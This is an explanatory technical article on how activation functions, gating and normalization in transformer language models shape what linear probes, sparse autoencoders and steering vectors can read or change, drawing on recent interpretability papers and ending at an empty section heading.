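# How Activation Functions and Normalization Affect Activation Monitoring and Steering in Language Models

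## What activation monitors read and what steering changes

A large language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes long lists of numbers, called activations, for each one. Activation monitoring means reading these numbers while the model runs to detect what the model is representing, such as that a request concerns a weapon or that a statement is false. Steering means changing the activations while the model runs to alter what it writes. Both techniques depend on the model's internal design because they work on its activations rather than its text.

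Activation functions and normalization layers directly affect both monitoring and steering. An activation function is a fixed nonlinear function that the model applies to numbers one at a time. Some of these functions turn every negative number into zero, while others only shrink negative numbers toward zero. A normalization layer rescales a whole vector before passing it to the next component. Together they determine which values keep their sign, size and order through the network, and so what a monitor can detect and how much of a steering change reaches later layers.

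### One token's path through a block

Most language models are transformers, which are stacks of similar blocks, often several dozen. At each token position, the model keeps a running vector called the residual stream, and every layer adds its output to that vector. The vector has the same length d throughout the stack, such as 768 in the small models of *Does the Mixer Matter?* (2026). Most models follow the pattern output = F(LNorm(input)) + input (Xiao and Zhu, *Foundations of Large Language Models*, 2026). The layer F takes a normalized copy of the stream as input, and the model adds its output to the original stream.

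A block runs through this pattern twice. Write x for the residual stream as it enters the block at one position:

1. a = Norm₁(x)
2. u = x + Attention(a)
3. z = Norm₂(u)
4. x′ = u + FFN(z)

Attention moves information between positions by combining the normalized vectors of the current token and earlier ones. The feed-forward layer (FFN), which many papers call the MLP, processes each position separately. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the same sequence for Llama, Meta's open-weight family, with separate learned weights in the two normalization layers.

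The two common kinds of normalization are LayerNorm, which subtracts the vector's mean and divides by its standard deviation, and RMSNorm, which skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square. Both rescale only a copy of the stream for the layer to use, and the layer's output is then added to the original stream.

### Neurons, read rows and write columns

The plain feed-forward layer multiplies by a matrix, applies an activation function φ to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix:

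FFN(z) = W_out φ(W_in z)

The middle vector has length m, which is usually several times d. Each of its m entries belongs to one neuron, and the whole formula splits into a sum over neurons:

FFN(z) = Σᵢ φ(readᵢ · z) writeᵢ

Here readᵢ is the i-th row of W_in and writeᵢ the i-th column of W_out. The dot stands for the dot product: multiply matching entries and add up the results. So the read row determines what drives the neuron, and the write column is the vector that the neuron adds to the residual stream. The number readᵢ · z is the neuron's pre-activation; after φ it becomes the post-activation. (Some models add a constant bias at each step. Llama and Gemma leave the biases out, as Xiao and Zhu note.)

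Most recent models use a gated layer, which has two matrices on the input side:

FFN(z) = W_down(φ(W_gate z) ⊙ W_up z) = Σᵢ φ(gateᵢ · z) (upᵢ · z) writeᵢ

The symbol ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication. A gated neuron has two read rows and one write column. The first row yields the gate value, which passes through the activation function φ, and the second yields the linear value, which does not. The product of φ's output and the linear value sets how much of the write column is added to the stream. If φ is the smooth function SiLU (also known as Swish), the layer is a SwiGLU layer; if φ is GELU, it is a GEGLU layer. Since the linear value can take either sign, the product can too, whatever φ does to negative inputs. *GLUScope* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2026), a tool for inspecting gated neurons, sorts each neuron's activity into four sign combinations, because an example with negative gate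 and linear values can mean something different from one where both are positive.

Names for these quantities vary, which causes mistakes. In this account, a gated neuron's pre-activation is its gate value, its post-activation is φ of the gate value, and the product of the post-activation and the linear value is a third quantity. Gerstner and Schütze, largely following the software library TransformerLens, label the gate value "hook_pre", the linear value "hook_pre_linear" and the product "hook_post". Someone who records "hook_post" in a SwiGLU model therefore gets the product rather than the post-activation as defined here. Notation for the layer's input also varies. *Limite 1B* (2026), the technical report on a small SwiGLU model, puts a bar over x to mark the normalized vector, but many papers write a bare x for whatever enters the feed-forward layer.

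### Probes, sparse autoencoders and steering vectors

A linear probe is a small classifier that takes a model's activations as input. To train one, researchers run the model on examples labelled for some property, record an activation vector h for each, and fit a weight vector w and a constant b so that the score w · h + b is high when the property is present and low when it is absent. For example, if h = (2, −1, 0.5), w = (0.5, −1, 2) and b = −1, the dot product is 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 and the score is 2, which the logistic function converts to a probability of about 0.88.

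Suppose an activation function had set the negative entry to zero before the probe read the vector. The dot product would fall to 2, the score to 1 and the probability to about 0.73. Training a probe on the zeroed vectors could shift its threshold to compensate for some of this. But that entry could no longer be used to distinguish an original −1 from an original −5, since both become zero. A property is linearly readable at some point in the network if a weighted sum like this one recovers it there, which is a stricter condition than the information being present in some form.

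A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites an activation vector as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Its encoder computes a strength for every feature, most of them zero on any one input, and its decoder multiplies each feature's direction by its strength and adds the results. It is trained to reconstruct the vector closely from few active features. Researchers build sparse autoencoders because of superposition, in which a model stores more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions. Gerstner and Schütze trace this work to Elhage and colleagues, who argued in 2022 that interpretable features are overlapping directions of this kind, not single neurons. They also cite several 2025 studies in which sparse autoencoders did not always beat simpler baselines, which is one reason people still read neurons. The encoder has its own activation function,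 so a sparse autoencoder can lose signs even where the model keeps them.

To steer a model, an operator adds a steering vector v, scaled by a chosen strength α, to an activation h at run time, giving h + αv. A common way to compute v is to take the average activation over prompts that show some behaviour and subtract the average over prompts that do not. In the example above, adding v = (0, 1, 0) at strength 2 turns h into (2, 1, 0.5) and lowers the probe's score from 2 to 0. The score always changes by α times w · v. The model's behaviour may not change with the score, because a direction that correlates with a property well enough for a probe may not affect the later layers in the way steering requires.

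### Where a reader or a vector can attach

Each of these tools works at one of six places in the block. The activation vectors at these places differ in length and in which operations have already been applied to them.

| Place | In symbols | Length | State of the values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream | x, or u after attention | d | Signed; not yet normalized |
| Normalized input | z (a for attention) | d | Rescaled; the vector the layer's weights multiply |
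| Pre-activation | W_in z, or the gate values W_gate z | m | Signed; before φ |
| Post-activation | φ(W_in z), or φ(W_gate z) | m | After φ; in a gated layer, the product follows |
| Layer output | FFN(z), or Attention(a) | d | The sum of what the layer writes |
| After the block's addition | x′ | d | The stream with this block's work included |

The last row of one block is the first row of the next, because each block's output x′ becomes the next block's input x. "The residual stream at layer 12" can therefore mean the input or the output of block 12, and a probe trained on one will give wrong readings when run on the other.

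Only some of these places are interchangeable for steering. In a plain block, adding v to the feed-forward layer's output gives the same x′ as adding v after the block's addition. The two are not equivalent in Google's Gemma 2. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) points out that the model applies another RMSNorm to each layer's output before adding it to the stream, so a vector added before that RMSNorm is rescaled with the rest of the output. A vector added to the normalized input changes what one layer reads and affects the stream only through that layer's output. Adding δ at the post-activation of a plain neuron changes the layer output by δ times the write column. In a gated neuron, δ is first multiplied by the linear value, so its effect can change in size, or even sign, from one token to the next.

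Because the block adds the feed-forward output to u, a probe's score on x′ is the sum of its scores on u and on the feed-forward output, apart from the constant b. The feed-forward score is itself a sum of one term per neuron. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* uses this on a residual-stream direction that separates true statements from false ones. Multiplying that direction by the transpose of W_down gives each neuron's weight, which is the dot product of the direction with the neuron's write column, so a developer doesn't need to fit a new probe on the much longer middle vector. For a pair of statements, one true and one false, the paper splits the difference in score into the change in the post-activations times the average linear values, plus the average post-activations times the change in the linear values. This identity is exact, and on real data it held to a relative error of 7.4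 × 10⁻⁸. A developer can use it to find out whether a truth signal enters a layer through the gates or through the linear values.

### What current open-weight models use

SwiGLU is the standard feed-forward design. *Prox* (2026), a paper on skipping unneeded neuron computations, calls it the most widely adopted gated variant and gives Qwen3, Llama 3 and Mistral as examples. Sebastian Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery*, an illustrated catalogue of open models, lists SwiGLU in IBM's Granite 4.1 (April 2026), Domyn Edge (October) and Marin's 535-billion-parameter base model (November). In Domyn Edge, the residual stream has 2,560 entries and the feed-forward layer has 9,728 neurons. Plain GELU layers, which have no gate, appear mostly in older models, and Xiao and Zhu list BERT, GPT-3 and BLOOM as examples. Much of the older software for reading neurons assumes a plain layer, while *GLUScope*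 handles gated ones.

Gemma is the best-known model family that still uses GELU, but its layer is gated, with GELU inside the gate (GEGLU). The GELU label can therefore mislead readers of Raschka's separate note on SiLU, which names Gemma as a family that still uses GELU and suggests that a model marked GELU has probably kept the more classical, ungated layer. Anyone planning to read Gemma's neurons can check the code for the second input matrix rather than relying on the function's name.

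A few developers instead use squared ReLU, which sets negative inputs to zero and squares positive ones. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 uses it (*Training nGPT*, 2026), as does Amazon's Ergo (Raschka, *Blog and Notes*, December 2, 2026). Others modify SwiGLU. *PowLU* (2026) compares standard SwiGLU with a clipped version and a new function in models of up to 124 billion parameters.

Models differ less in normalization. *Bug or Feature²* (2026) reports that RMSNorm has replaced LayerNorm in Llama, Mistral, Gemma, Qwen and DeepSeek, and in most other open-weight models since 2023. Its placement still varies. Domyn Edge applies RMSNorm both before and after each layer, as do recent models from Liquid AI and Aleph Alpha in Raschka's catalogue, so these models need the same caution as Gemma 2.

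Some of the newest designs also complicate the list of attachment points. Many large models replace the single feed-forward layer with a set of smaller ones, called experts, and send each token to only a few. Marin's model uses 8 of 384, plus 2 that process every token. A monitor on one neuron of a routed expert has nothing to read on most tokens. GLM-5.4 runs layers 27 to 54 twice, so a monitor on layer 30 gets two vectors per token, and its maker has to specify which one it was trained on. DeepSeek V4 and Tencent's Hy4 widen the residual path with hyper-connections, which give Hy4 four parallel streams. Kimi K3 departs further from the simple sum. *Low-Rank Attention Residuals* (2026) describes how its 93 layers are divided into eight groups, with each layer's input coming from a learned selection among at most nine vectors: the input embedding, summaries of the finished groups, and the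 running total of the current one. In such a model, that selection limits how strongly a steering vector added early reaches a late layer.

### Two practical questions

Most practitioners start from a trained model whose activation function and normalization are already fixed. They still have to work out where to attach the monitor or steering vector, and which neighbouring point would lose the sign or size information that the tool relies on.

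A developer training a new model can also choose its activation function and normalization, but replacing SwiGLU can make pretraining less efficient. *Training nGPT* compared SwiGLU with squared ReLU in the same architecture, with equal parameter counts and equal amounts of arithmetic. SwiGLU's training loss was lower, by a margin that grew with the compute budget and reached 1%. SwiGLU ran up to 5% slower, but the paper estimates that its net advantage was still 15 to 20% in pretraining speed. nGPT is a transformer variant with unusual normalization, so the gap may be different in ordinary RMSNorm models. A developer would have to weigh roughly this loss of speed against how much easier a rectified function made the model to oversee.

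## What each activation function keeps and what it discards

How much a monitor can learn from an activation function's output depends on whether the function is monotone and whether it is injective. With a monotone function, a higher pre-activation never gives a lower output. An injective function gives every input a different output, so the input can in principle be recovered from the output. The table shows five common functions at four inputs.

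| Function | Formula | x = −5 | x = −2 | x = −0.1 | x = 2 | Monotone | Injective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | max(0, x) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | Yes | No |
| GELU | x · Φ(x) | −0.000001 | −0.046 | −0.046 | 1.95 | No | No |
| SiLU | x / (1 + e⁻ˣ) | −0.033 | −0.238 | −0.048 | 1.76 | No | No |
| Sigmoid | 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ) | 0.007 | 0.119 | 0.475 | 0.88 | Yes | Yes |
| Softplus | ln(1 + eˣ) | 0.007 | 0.127 | 0.644 | 2.13 | Yes | Yes |

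### Function by function

ReLU outputs x when x is positive and 0 otherwise. A post-activation of 0 shows only that the pre-activation was not positive, since −0.1, −2 and −5 all become 0. If a neuron's pre-activation is negative on every input, its output is always 0, which Fernandez and Mali (2024) describe as the "dying ReLU" problem in *TeLU Activation Function for Fast and Stable Deep Learning*. A monitor attached after the activation function gets no information from such a neuron. Squared ReLU, which Nemotron 3 and Ergo use, also turns every negative value into 0. It squares positive values, which keeps their order but changes the distances between them, so 0.5 becomes 0.25 and 3 becomes 9.

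GELU multiplies x by Φ(x), the probability that a draw from the standard normal distribution falls below x. That probability is always positive, so the output keeps the sign of the input. GELU discards some information about how negative an input is. As x falls from 0, the output falls to a minimum of −0.17 near x = −0.75 and then climbs back toward 0, so every output between −0.17 and 0 comes from two different inputs. For example, −2 and −0.1 both give about −0.046. To the left of the minimum, raising the input lowers the output, which also makes it harder to predict a neuron's behaviour from its weights.

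SiLU multiplies x by the sigmoid of x. Its curve is shaped like GELU's but has a deeper and wider dip. The minimum is −0.28, near x = −1.28, and inputs of −2 and −0.73 both give about −0.24. The negative tail also fades more slowly. At −5, SiLU outputs −0.033, while GELU outputs about minus one millionth. With either function, two different inputs can give the same output only if both are negative. Above zero, both functions strictly increase, and *Directional Linear Separability of Neural Representations* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows that the output stays between half the input and the full input.

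Sigmoid and softplus are strictly increasing, so in exact arithmetic different inputs always give different outputs. Their outputs are always positive, but this doesn't discard the input's sign, because positive inputs give outputs above 0.5 for sigmoid and above about 0.69 for softplus, while negative inputs give outputs below those values. Rounding can still make different inputs indistinguishable. In bfloat16, a 16-bit number format common in language models, the sigmoids of 7 and 10 both round to exactly 1.

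A gated neuron has two inputs and one output, so it has many more collisions. A SwiGLU neuron with gate value 0.5 and linear value 1.73 outputs SiLU(0.5) × 1.73 ≈ 0.311 × 1.73 ≈ 0.54. With gate value −1 and linear value −2, it outputs SiLU(−1) × (−2) ≈ −0.269 × (−2) ≈ 0.54 again. For any gate value other than 0, some linear value gives this output. The output alone doesn't show whether both values were positive or both negative, which *GLUScope* treats as separate cases. Recording the gate and linear values separately avoids this problem, and the output is easy to compute from them later.

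### Absent, or present but not linearly readable

Suppose a monitor must distinguish class A from class B using one neuron. The neuron's pre-activation is −3 for every A example and either −0.75 or 0.5 for each B example. A threshold at −2 separates the classes perfectly.

ReLU maps all the A examples and the B examples at −0.75 to 0, so no probe, however complex, can distinguish them from that neuron's output alone.

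After GELU, the A examples have the value −0.004 and the B examples have −0.170 or 0.346. A now lies between the two groups of B examples, so a linear probe can't separate A from B with a single threshold. The information is still present, because a nonlinear probe could identify A by checking for values very close to −0.004.

GELU can also make examples easier to separate. If the A examples had been at −0.75 and the B examples at −3 or 0.5, no single threshold on the pre-activation would have separated them, but a threshold of −0.1 on the GELU output would have.

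A layer can preserve information that individual neurons discard. Suppose a ReLU layer with 3,072 neurons reads a vector of 768 numbers, and about half the neurons are positive on a given token. Each positive neuron gives one exact linear equation about the input, so there are about 1,536 equations for 768 unknowns, which is usually enough to solve for the input completely. But a different set of neurons is positive on the next token, so no fixed weighted sum of the layer's outputs recovers the input on every token. A linear probe may therefore be unable to use information that the layer preserves.

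### Different prompts, different internal states

Although single neurons lose so much, a whole language model almost never confuses one prompt with another. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that under fairly general conditions, any two different prompts give different vectors at the last token with probability one. The theorem covers decoder-only transformers, the standard kind that predicts each token from earlier ones, with a finite vocabulary and a maximum prompt length. It assumes that training starts from random weights drawn from a continuous distribution and runs for a finite number of gradient descent steps, with step sizes between 0 and 1.

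The proof also needs every component to be real-analytic, meaning that near each point the component equals a convergent power series. It runs as follows:

1. Fix two different prompts and treat the squared distance between their final vectors as a function of the model's weights. This function is real-analytic too.
2. A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero, which a random draw from a continuous distribution has no chance of hitting.
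3. The distance is not zero everywhere, because some choice of weights separates the prompts. For example, one attention head can copy information from the first token at which they differ.
4. There are finitely many pairs of prompts, so the weights that cause any collision at all still form a set of measure zero.
5. A gradient descent step can stretch or bend the space of weights, but it cannot squeeze a region with positive volume into such a thin set. Training therefore does not create collisions.

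GELU can map two different inputs to the same output, but two prompts collide only if every entry of their final vectors matches, and for almost all weights that does not happen. Someone can still build a collision deliberately, for instance by giving two tokens the same embedding.

The proof covers sigmoid, SiLU, GELU, SwiGLU and GEGLU, and softplus also meets its conditions. ReLU does not, because it has a corner at zero, and neither does squared ReLU, whose second derivative jumps there. Nikolaou and colleagues surveyed 18 models, including Llama 3, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V3, and found only real-analytic functions. The proof doesn't cover the newer squared-ReLU models, but that is not evidence that they map different prompts to the same representation. In *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, Von Strauss (2025) thinks a similar argument could handle ReLU but does not develop it.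 He also notes that the theory treats weights as exact real numbers and leaves out gradient clipping and low-precision updates, both common in practice.

Tests on real models are consistent with the theorem. Nikolaou and colleagues ran 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, web text and code through six models or model families, including GPT-2, Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Mistral. They compared the last-token vectors of every pair of prompts, about 5 billion pairs, and found no collisions, which they defined as distances below 10⁻⁶. In Llama-3.1-8B, the closest pair was 0.001 apart after the first layer and 0.620 apart after the last. For GPT-2 Small and Gemma3-1B, they also took the ten prompts whose vectors were closest together and added every possible next token to each. None of the resulting pairs, more than 343 billion per model, collided.

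They then recovered prompts from activations with an algorithm called SipIt, which works from left to right. The vector at each position depends only on that token and the ones before it, so once SipIt knows the earlier tokens, it can try candidates for the next one until the model reproduces the recorded vector. On 100 GPT-2 Small prompts of 20 tokens each, ten of them random token sequences, it recovered every token in an average of 28 seconds per prompt. Trying candidates in random order took over an hour. SipIt needs the model itself and the vectors at every position of one layer. Recovering a whole prompt from the last vector alone is possible in principle, but the paper gives no efficient method. Even so, a team that logs activations for monitoring should protect them as carefully as the users' text.

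Compressing stored activations by heavy rounding can break injectivity. Von Strauss proved that rounding each entry of a vector of length d to a grid with spacing δ creates no collisions if δ is smaller than the smallest distance between any two prompts' vectors divided by √d. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, he found no collisions when he rounded the activations to 8 bits, but 1,713 colliding pairs at 4 bits, mostly in the deeper layers. His grid had to cover the largest entry in each layer, so a few extreme values made the spacing coarse for all the others. Nikolaou and colleagues rounded the model's weights, rather than its activations, to 4 bits and saw no collisions.

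### What injectivity leaves open for a monitor

Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that when a probe fails, missing information is not the reason. However, the theorem guarantees only that a dangerous request and a harmless one have different vectors, not that a simple probe can find a boundary that separates dangerous requests from harmless ones. Similarly, if a library gave every book a random serial number, each number would identify exactly one book, but nobody could tell a book's subject from its number without a catalogue.

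*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) sketches how a small change to the proof extends the result from internal activations to the probabilities that a model assigns to the next token. Those probabilities therefore also identify the prompt, in the same idealized sense, but few people would expect a linear probe on them to detect everything the prompt contains.

*Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) trained probes to detect sentiment in film reviews. On Qwen3-8B, a linear probe averaged 86.2% accuracy across four layers on the prompt but 77.4% on the twentieth generated token, even though the theorem applies equally at both positions. Two small neural-network probes, which are slightly more flexible, did not recover the lost accuracy. They scored 85.9% and 85.7% on the prompt and about 76% on the twentieth token.

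Further training can also change how well a probe works. *Represented but misread* (2026) compared base models with their post-trained versions, which are trained further to behave as assistants. Probes at the input-text positions changed little. At the last position, where the model forms its answer, probes fitted separately to each version still worked, but in four of the six model families they did worse on at least one set of texts after post-training. A developer who changes checkpoints would have to retest a probe even if both checkpoints keep every prompt distinct.

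The presence of information in a model's activations does not show that the model relies on it. Bell (2026), in *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle*, identified the 128 directions in a middle-layer vector of Mistral-7B to which the model's prediction error was most sensitive on a small sample. Removing them barely changed the next-token probabilities, which shifted by 0.06 nats on a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. Keeping only those directions ruined the predictions. A probe could presumably read information along the removed directions that the model does not need. The finding is limited because the chosen directions varied from sample to sample and GPT-2 models showed the opposite pattern.

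### When two classes stay separable

A more useful question for monitoring is whether two classes that a linear probe can separate before an activation function remain separable after it. Wei and colleagues score this for a class A and a competing class B. They consider every flat boundary that keeps all of A on one side and find the one that lets in the fewest B examples:

s(A, B) = 1 − (fewest B examples on A's side) / (number of A examples)

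A score of 1 means that some linear probe separates the classes perfectly.

Multiplying by a matrix and adding a constant provably leaves the score unchanged, provided that two different inputs never give the same output. The matrix W_in usually meets this condition, because it maps a vector of d numbers to a longer vector of m numbers. So a linear probe on all m pre-activations can separate exactly the same classes as a linear probe on the normalized input z, even though z is several times shorter.

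The activation function can raise or lower the score. For ReLU, GELU and SiLU, Wei and colleagues give a condition under which the classes remain separable. They replace each post-activation value with a range that must contain it. For example, if a SiLU input is below −1.28, the range is −0.28 to 0. Weighting these ranges by the probe's coefficients and adding them gives each example a lowest and a highest possible probe score. The classes remain separable if every B example's lowest score is above every A example's highest.

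Meeting the condition guarantees separability, but A and B can still be separable when it fails. Suppose A has a pre-activation of −2 and B has −4 at a single SiLU neuron. Both fall in the same range, so the condition fails. Their outputs are −0.238 and −0.072, which a new threshold can separate. However, the order has reversed, so a monitor still using "lower means B" would be wrong every time. With ReLU, both outputs would be 0, so no threshold could separate them.

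In 18,360 experiments with small artificial datasets, the condition guaranteed in 8,202 cases (about 45%) that no previously excluded B example would return. In all of those cases, the improvement was at least as large as the theory predicted. The paper also constructs weights that make inseparable classes separable after any of the three functions, and the construction worked in all 600 tests.

Wei and colleagues found a similar effect in a trained vision transformer, which processes pieces of an image much as a language model processes tokens. They tested whether each of 200 image classes was linearly separable from all the others. In the first feed-forward layer, their search found 7 separable classes before GELU and 177 after. From the third layer on, it found 177 both before and after. A post-activation probe therefore had a clear advantage only in the earliest layers. These figures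 are for training images, so they do not show how well a probe would do on new ones. The search can also miss separable classes. The analysis does not cover the multiplication in gated neurons, which most current language models use.

*Low-dimensional topology of deep neural networks* (Ren and Lim, 2026) helps explain how a non-monotone activation function can make data easier to separate. Ren and Lim trained networks with three neurons per layer to distinguish points on two interlocked rings. They proved that no such network can do this perfectly with a monotone function, however many layers it has. GELU, which is non-monotone, can fold the space and so separate the rings. In 30 runs at each depth, no ReLU network exceeded 92.8% accuracy, while the best GELU networks reached 100%.

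This limit disappears in a network that adds each layer's input back to its output, as transformers do, because x + 2·ReLU(−x) equals the absolute value of x, which is a fold. ReLU networks with this addition also reached 100%. Attention and extra width remove the limit as well. A developer who prefers a monotone function because it is easier to read can therefore use one in a transformer without this particular loss of ability.

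### Choosing between pre-activation and post-activation

A neuron's pre-activation shows what drives it, and its post-activation shows what it contributes to the residual stream. In a gated neuron, the gate and linear values show what drives it, and their product shows its contribution. If there is room to store only one stage, the earlier one is the better choice, because the later values can be computed from it but the earlier values often can't be recovered from the later ones.

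For a linear probe on a whole layer, the normalized input is a good starting point, since the pre-activations are equally separable but have more dimensions. Post-activations are worth trying if that probe does poorly, especially in early layers. The comparison should use new examples, because post-activations can spread the training examples over many more dimensions, which makes them easier to separate even when the boundary does not generalize.

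The pre-activation can also hold distinctions that the neuron does not pass on. A monitor that relies on the difference between two negative pre-activations in a ReLU neuron may detect something real about the input, but this does not show that the neuron passed that information on.

Many monitors avoid the choice by reading the residual stream. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) trained its probes on the stream in Llama-3.3-70B, before normalization, at layer 31 of 80. It used cross-validation, which repeatedly tests a probe on examples held out from its training, to help select the layer. No activation function acts on the stream directly, so the function affects these monitors only through what neurons in earlier layers have added to the stream.

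## Reading single neurons whose negative values carry meaning

The usual way to find out what a neuron responds to is to run the model on a large body of text, save the passages where the neuron's activation is highest, and look for what they have in common. If they all mention boats, the neuron gets the label "boats". Neel Nanda's 2022 website Neuroscope shows such passages for the neurons of a range of models. It inspired Gerstner and Schütze to build *GLUScope*.

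Interpreting a neuron from the passages that activate it most strongly suits ReLU. When a ReLU neuron's pre-activation is negative, the neuron adds nothing to the residual stream, so those passages need no explanation. When it is positive, a higher value always means a larger contribution. The negative outputs of GELU and SiLU are small, and many researchers have treated both functions as a slightly rounded ReLU. *Negative Pre-Activations Differentiate Syntax* (Kong, Ning and colleagues, 2025) tested that assumption by removing negative values from a few neurons and measuring what the model lost.

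### Picking out Wasserstein neurons

Kong and colleagues concentrated on Wasserstein neurons, a small group that several of the same researchers had described earlier. They found them in three steps:

1. Run the test portion of WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, through the model and record each neuron's pre-activation at every token. In a gated neuron, this is the gate value.
2. Rescale each neuron's values to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1.
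3. Compute the Wasserstein distance between those values and a standard normal distribution. It measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other.

A neuron whose values follow a bell curve scores near 0, and one with several humps or a long tail scores higher. Neurons with high scores also tend to have very different pre-activations on similar inputs. The paper measures this separately by taking random pairs of inputs and dividing the difference in pre-activation by the distance between the input vectors. In Llama 3.1 8B, 67 to 83% of the neurons in the top 1% by one measure were also in the top 1% by the other, depending on the layer.

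In models with GELU or SiLU, these distributions are unusual mostly in their negative values, which a list of top activations would leave out.

### Removing the negative values

The intervention replaces each chosen neuron's pre-activation a with max(a, 0) just before the activation function. GELU and SiLU map 0 to 0, so a chosen neuron contributes nothing when its pre-activation is negative and is unchanged otherwise. Kong and colleagues applied this to the top 1% of neurons in every layer of Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B v0.3 and Qwen3 8B Base.

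They compared the results with two controls. The random control zeroed the negative values of equally many randomly chosen neurons, with ten different draws. The matched control was needed because any serious damage to a model might hurt its grammar. It zeroed the negative values of the neurons with the lowest Wasserstein distances, adding neurons until the model's perplexity (a measure of how badly it predicts text) had risen as much as in the main experiment. Matching the effect of 1% of Wasserstein neurons took about 20% of the other neurons in Qwen, 35% in Llama and 50% in Mistral. Zeroing the negative values of the top 2% of Wasserstein neurons doubled perplexity in Llama and Mistral, while Qwen's doubled at 5%.

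The grammar tests were BLiMP, with 67,000 pairs of sentences, and TSE, with about 350,000. Each pair contains a grammatical sentence and a nearly identical ungrammatical one, and the model is right if it gives the grammatical one a higher probability. Guessing would score 50%. The table averages the scores from eight other benchmarks, which cover science, common sense, reading comprehension and truthfulness.

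| Model | Test | Unchanged | Top 1% | Random control | Matched control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | TSE | 84.4 | 55.2 | 84.1 | 85.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | BLiMP | 81.2 | 77.5 | 81.1 | 81.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Eight others | 73.8 | 69.9 | 73.9 | 63.3 |
| Mistral 7B | TSE | 84.6 | 54.6 | 84.5 | 87.2 |
| Mistral 7B | BLiMP | 83.3 | 77.9 | 83.2 | 82.8 |
| Mistral 7B | Eight others | 73.2 | 72.3 | 73.2 | 65.1 |
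| Qwen3 8B | TSE | 84.8 | 78.6 | 84.7 | 82.4 |
| Qwen3 8B | BLiMP | 82.5 | 80.6 | 82.4 | 81.3 |
| Qwen3 8B | Eight others | 74.9 | 72.9 | 74.8 | 73.2 |

In Llama and Mistral, the main intervention lowered TSE accuracy by about 30 points, nearly to chance, while the matched control raised it slightly. Accuracy on BLiMP, which covers a wider range of grammar, fell by only 4 to 5 points. On the other benchmarks, the matched control did far more harm than the main intervention. This also counts against treating negative values as having no effect, because the control removed only the negative values of unremarkable neurons. The contrast was much weaker in Qwen, where TSE accuracy fell by 6 points under the main intervention and 2 under the matched control, and the two did about equal harm on the other benchmarks.

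In Llama, the extra errors fell on determiners, punctuation, auxiliary verbs and particles, not on nouns, main verbs, adjectives or adverbs. The intervention had the most effect in the early layers. Intervening in the first four layers alone raised the error rate by 20% on TSE's test of words such as "any" and "ever", which need a negative context.

### How two negative values separate two words

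Neuron 5176 in the second layer of Pythia 1.4B, a plain GELU model, can distinguish two tokens even when both give it negative pre-activations. Kong and colleagues took 1,000 random pairs of tokens and found the ten that this neuron separated most, relative to how similar their input vectors were. One of these pairs was "for" and "the". In eight of the ten pairs, both pre-activations were negative, but one was much further below zero. ReLU would map both to 0. GELU maps the very negative value almost to 0 and leaves the milder one visibly negative, so the next layer gets two different numbers.

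In every layer of Pythia 1.4B but the first, pairs of two negative values made up at least 30% of the pairs that high-scoring neurons separated most. In Llama, pairs with one positive and one negative value were more common, although the early layers had more both-negative pairs than the later ones. Zeroing negative values reduced grammatical accuracy more in the layers with more both-negative pairs. But some of this correlation follows from the method, because zeroing erases the whole difference between two negative values and only part of the difference between a negative and a positive one. Kong and colleagues call the correlation suggestive for that reason.

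Kong and colleagues used Pythia's published checkpoints to follow the same neurons through training. The neurons' Wasserstein distances rose sharply within the first 25,000 steps, or about 50 billion tokens. As those distances grew, zeroing the neurons' negative values damaged grammar more, while neither control showed much of a trend.

### Sign or size

Kong and colleagues tried other changes to SiLU in the top-scoring neurons to test whether these neurons might need only some small output for negative inputs, whatever its sign. Replacing the curve with a straight line for positive inputs made almost no difference. Zeroing the positive values did more damage than zeroing the negative ones. When 2% of neurons were changed, the most damaging change was making each negative output positive while keeping its size, which raised perplexity from 6.50 to 2,277.

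Flipping an output's sign moves it twice as far from its original value as zeroing it does, so flipping should do somewhat more damage. But the greater distance hardly explains the gap, since zeroing 2% of the neurons only doubled perplexity in Llama and Mistral. Flipping also keeps the overall size of the activations about the same, so it is unlikely to cause the damage by disturbing the next normalization layer.

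The paper's comparison with a ReLU model, OPT-1.3B, is weaker evidence. In the OPT Wasserstein neurons it shows, most pre-activations form a single, roughly bell-shaped peak below zero, with some smaller bumps on the positive side. In those from Pythia 1.4B, the peak is near zero and the clearer extra bumps are negative. ReLU could well cause this difference, because training gains nothing from arranging negative values that ReLU then sets to zero. But OPT and Pythia come from different developers and differ in other ways too, so the comparison does not isolate ReLU's effect.

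### The four sign combinations of a gated neuron

In Llama, Mistral and Qwen, the values Kong and colleagues zeroed were gate values. The sign of a gated neuron's output also depends on its linear value, as these examples for a SwiGLU neuron show.

| Gate value | Linear value | Output | Effect on the residual stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 5.28 | Adds the write column |
| 2 | −3 | −5.28 | Subtracts the write column |
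| −1 | 3 | −0.81 | Subtracts a little of it |
| −1 | −3 | 0.81 | Adds a little of it |

Gate values are usually negative. *Closed Gates Leak* (Dam and Gopalakrishnan, 2026) defines a gate as closed when its value is zero or below, and found that 62 to 83% of gates were closed at a given token in ten gated models. Searching for a neuron's highest outputs therefore shows little about what it does on most text.

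*GLUScope* handles this by keeping a separate list of examples for each sign combination. Gerstner and Schütze ran OLMo-7B, an open model, on 20 million tokens of its public training data. For every neuron, they counted how often each sign combination occurred, and for each combination they saved the 16 strongest examples of the gate value, the post-activation, the linear value and the output. The run took about five days on one A100 graphics processor. Producing a page for any neuron now takes under a minute.

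### What the weights suggest about a neuron

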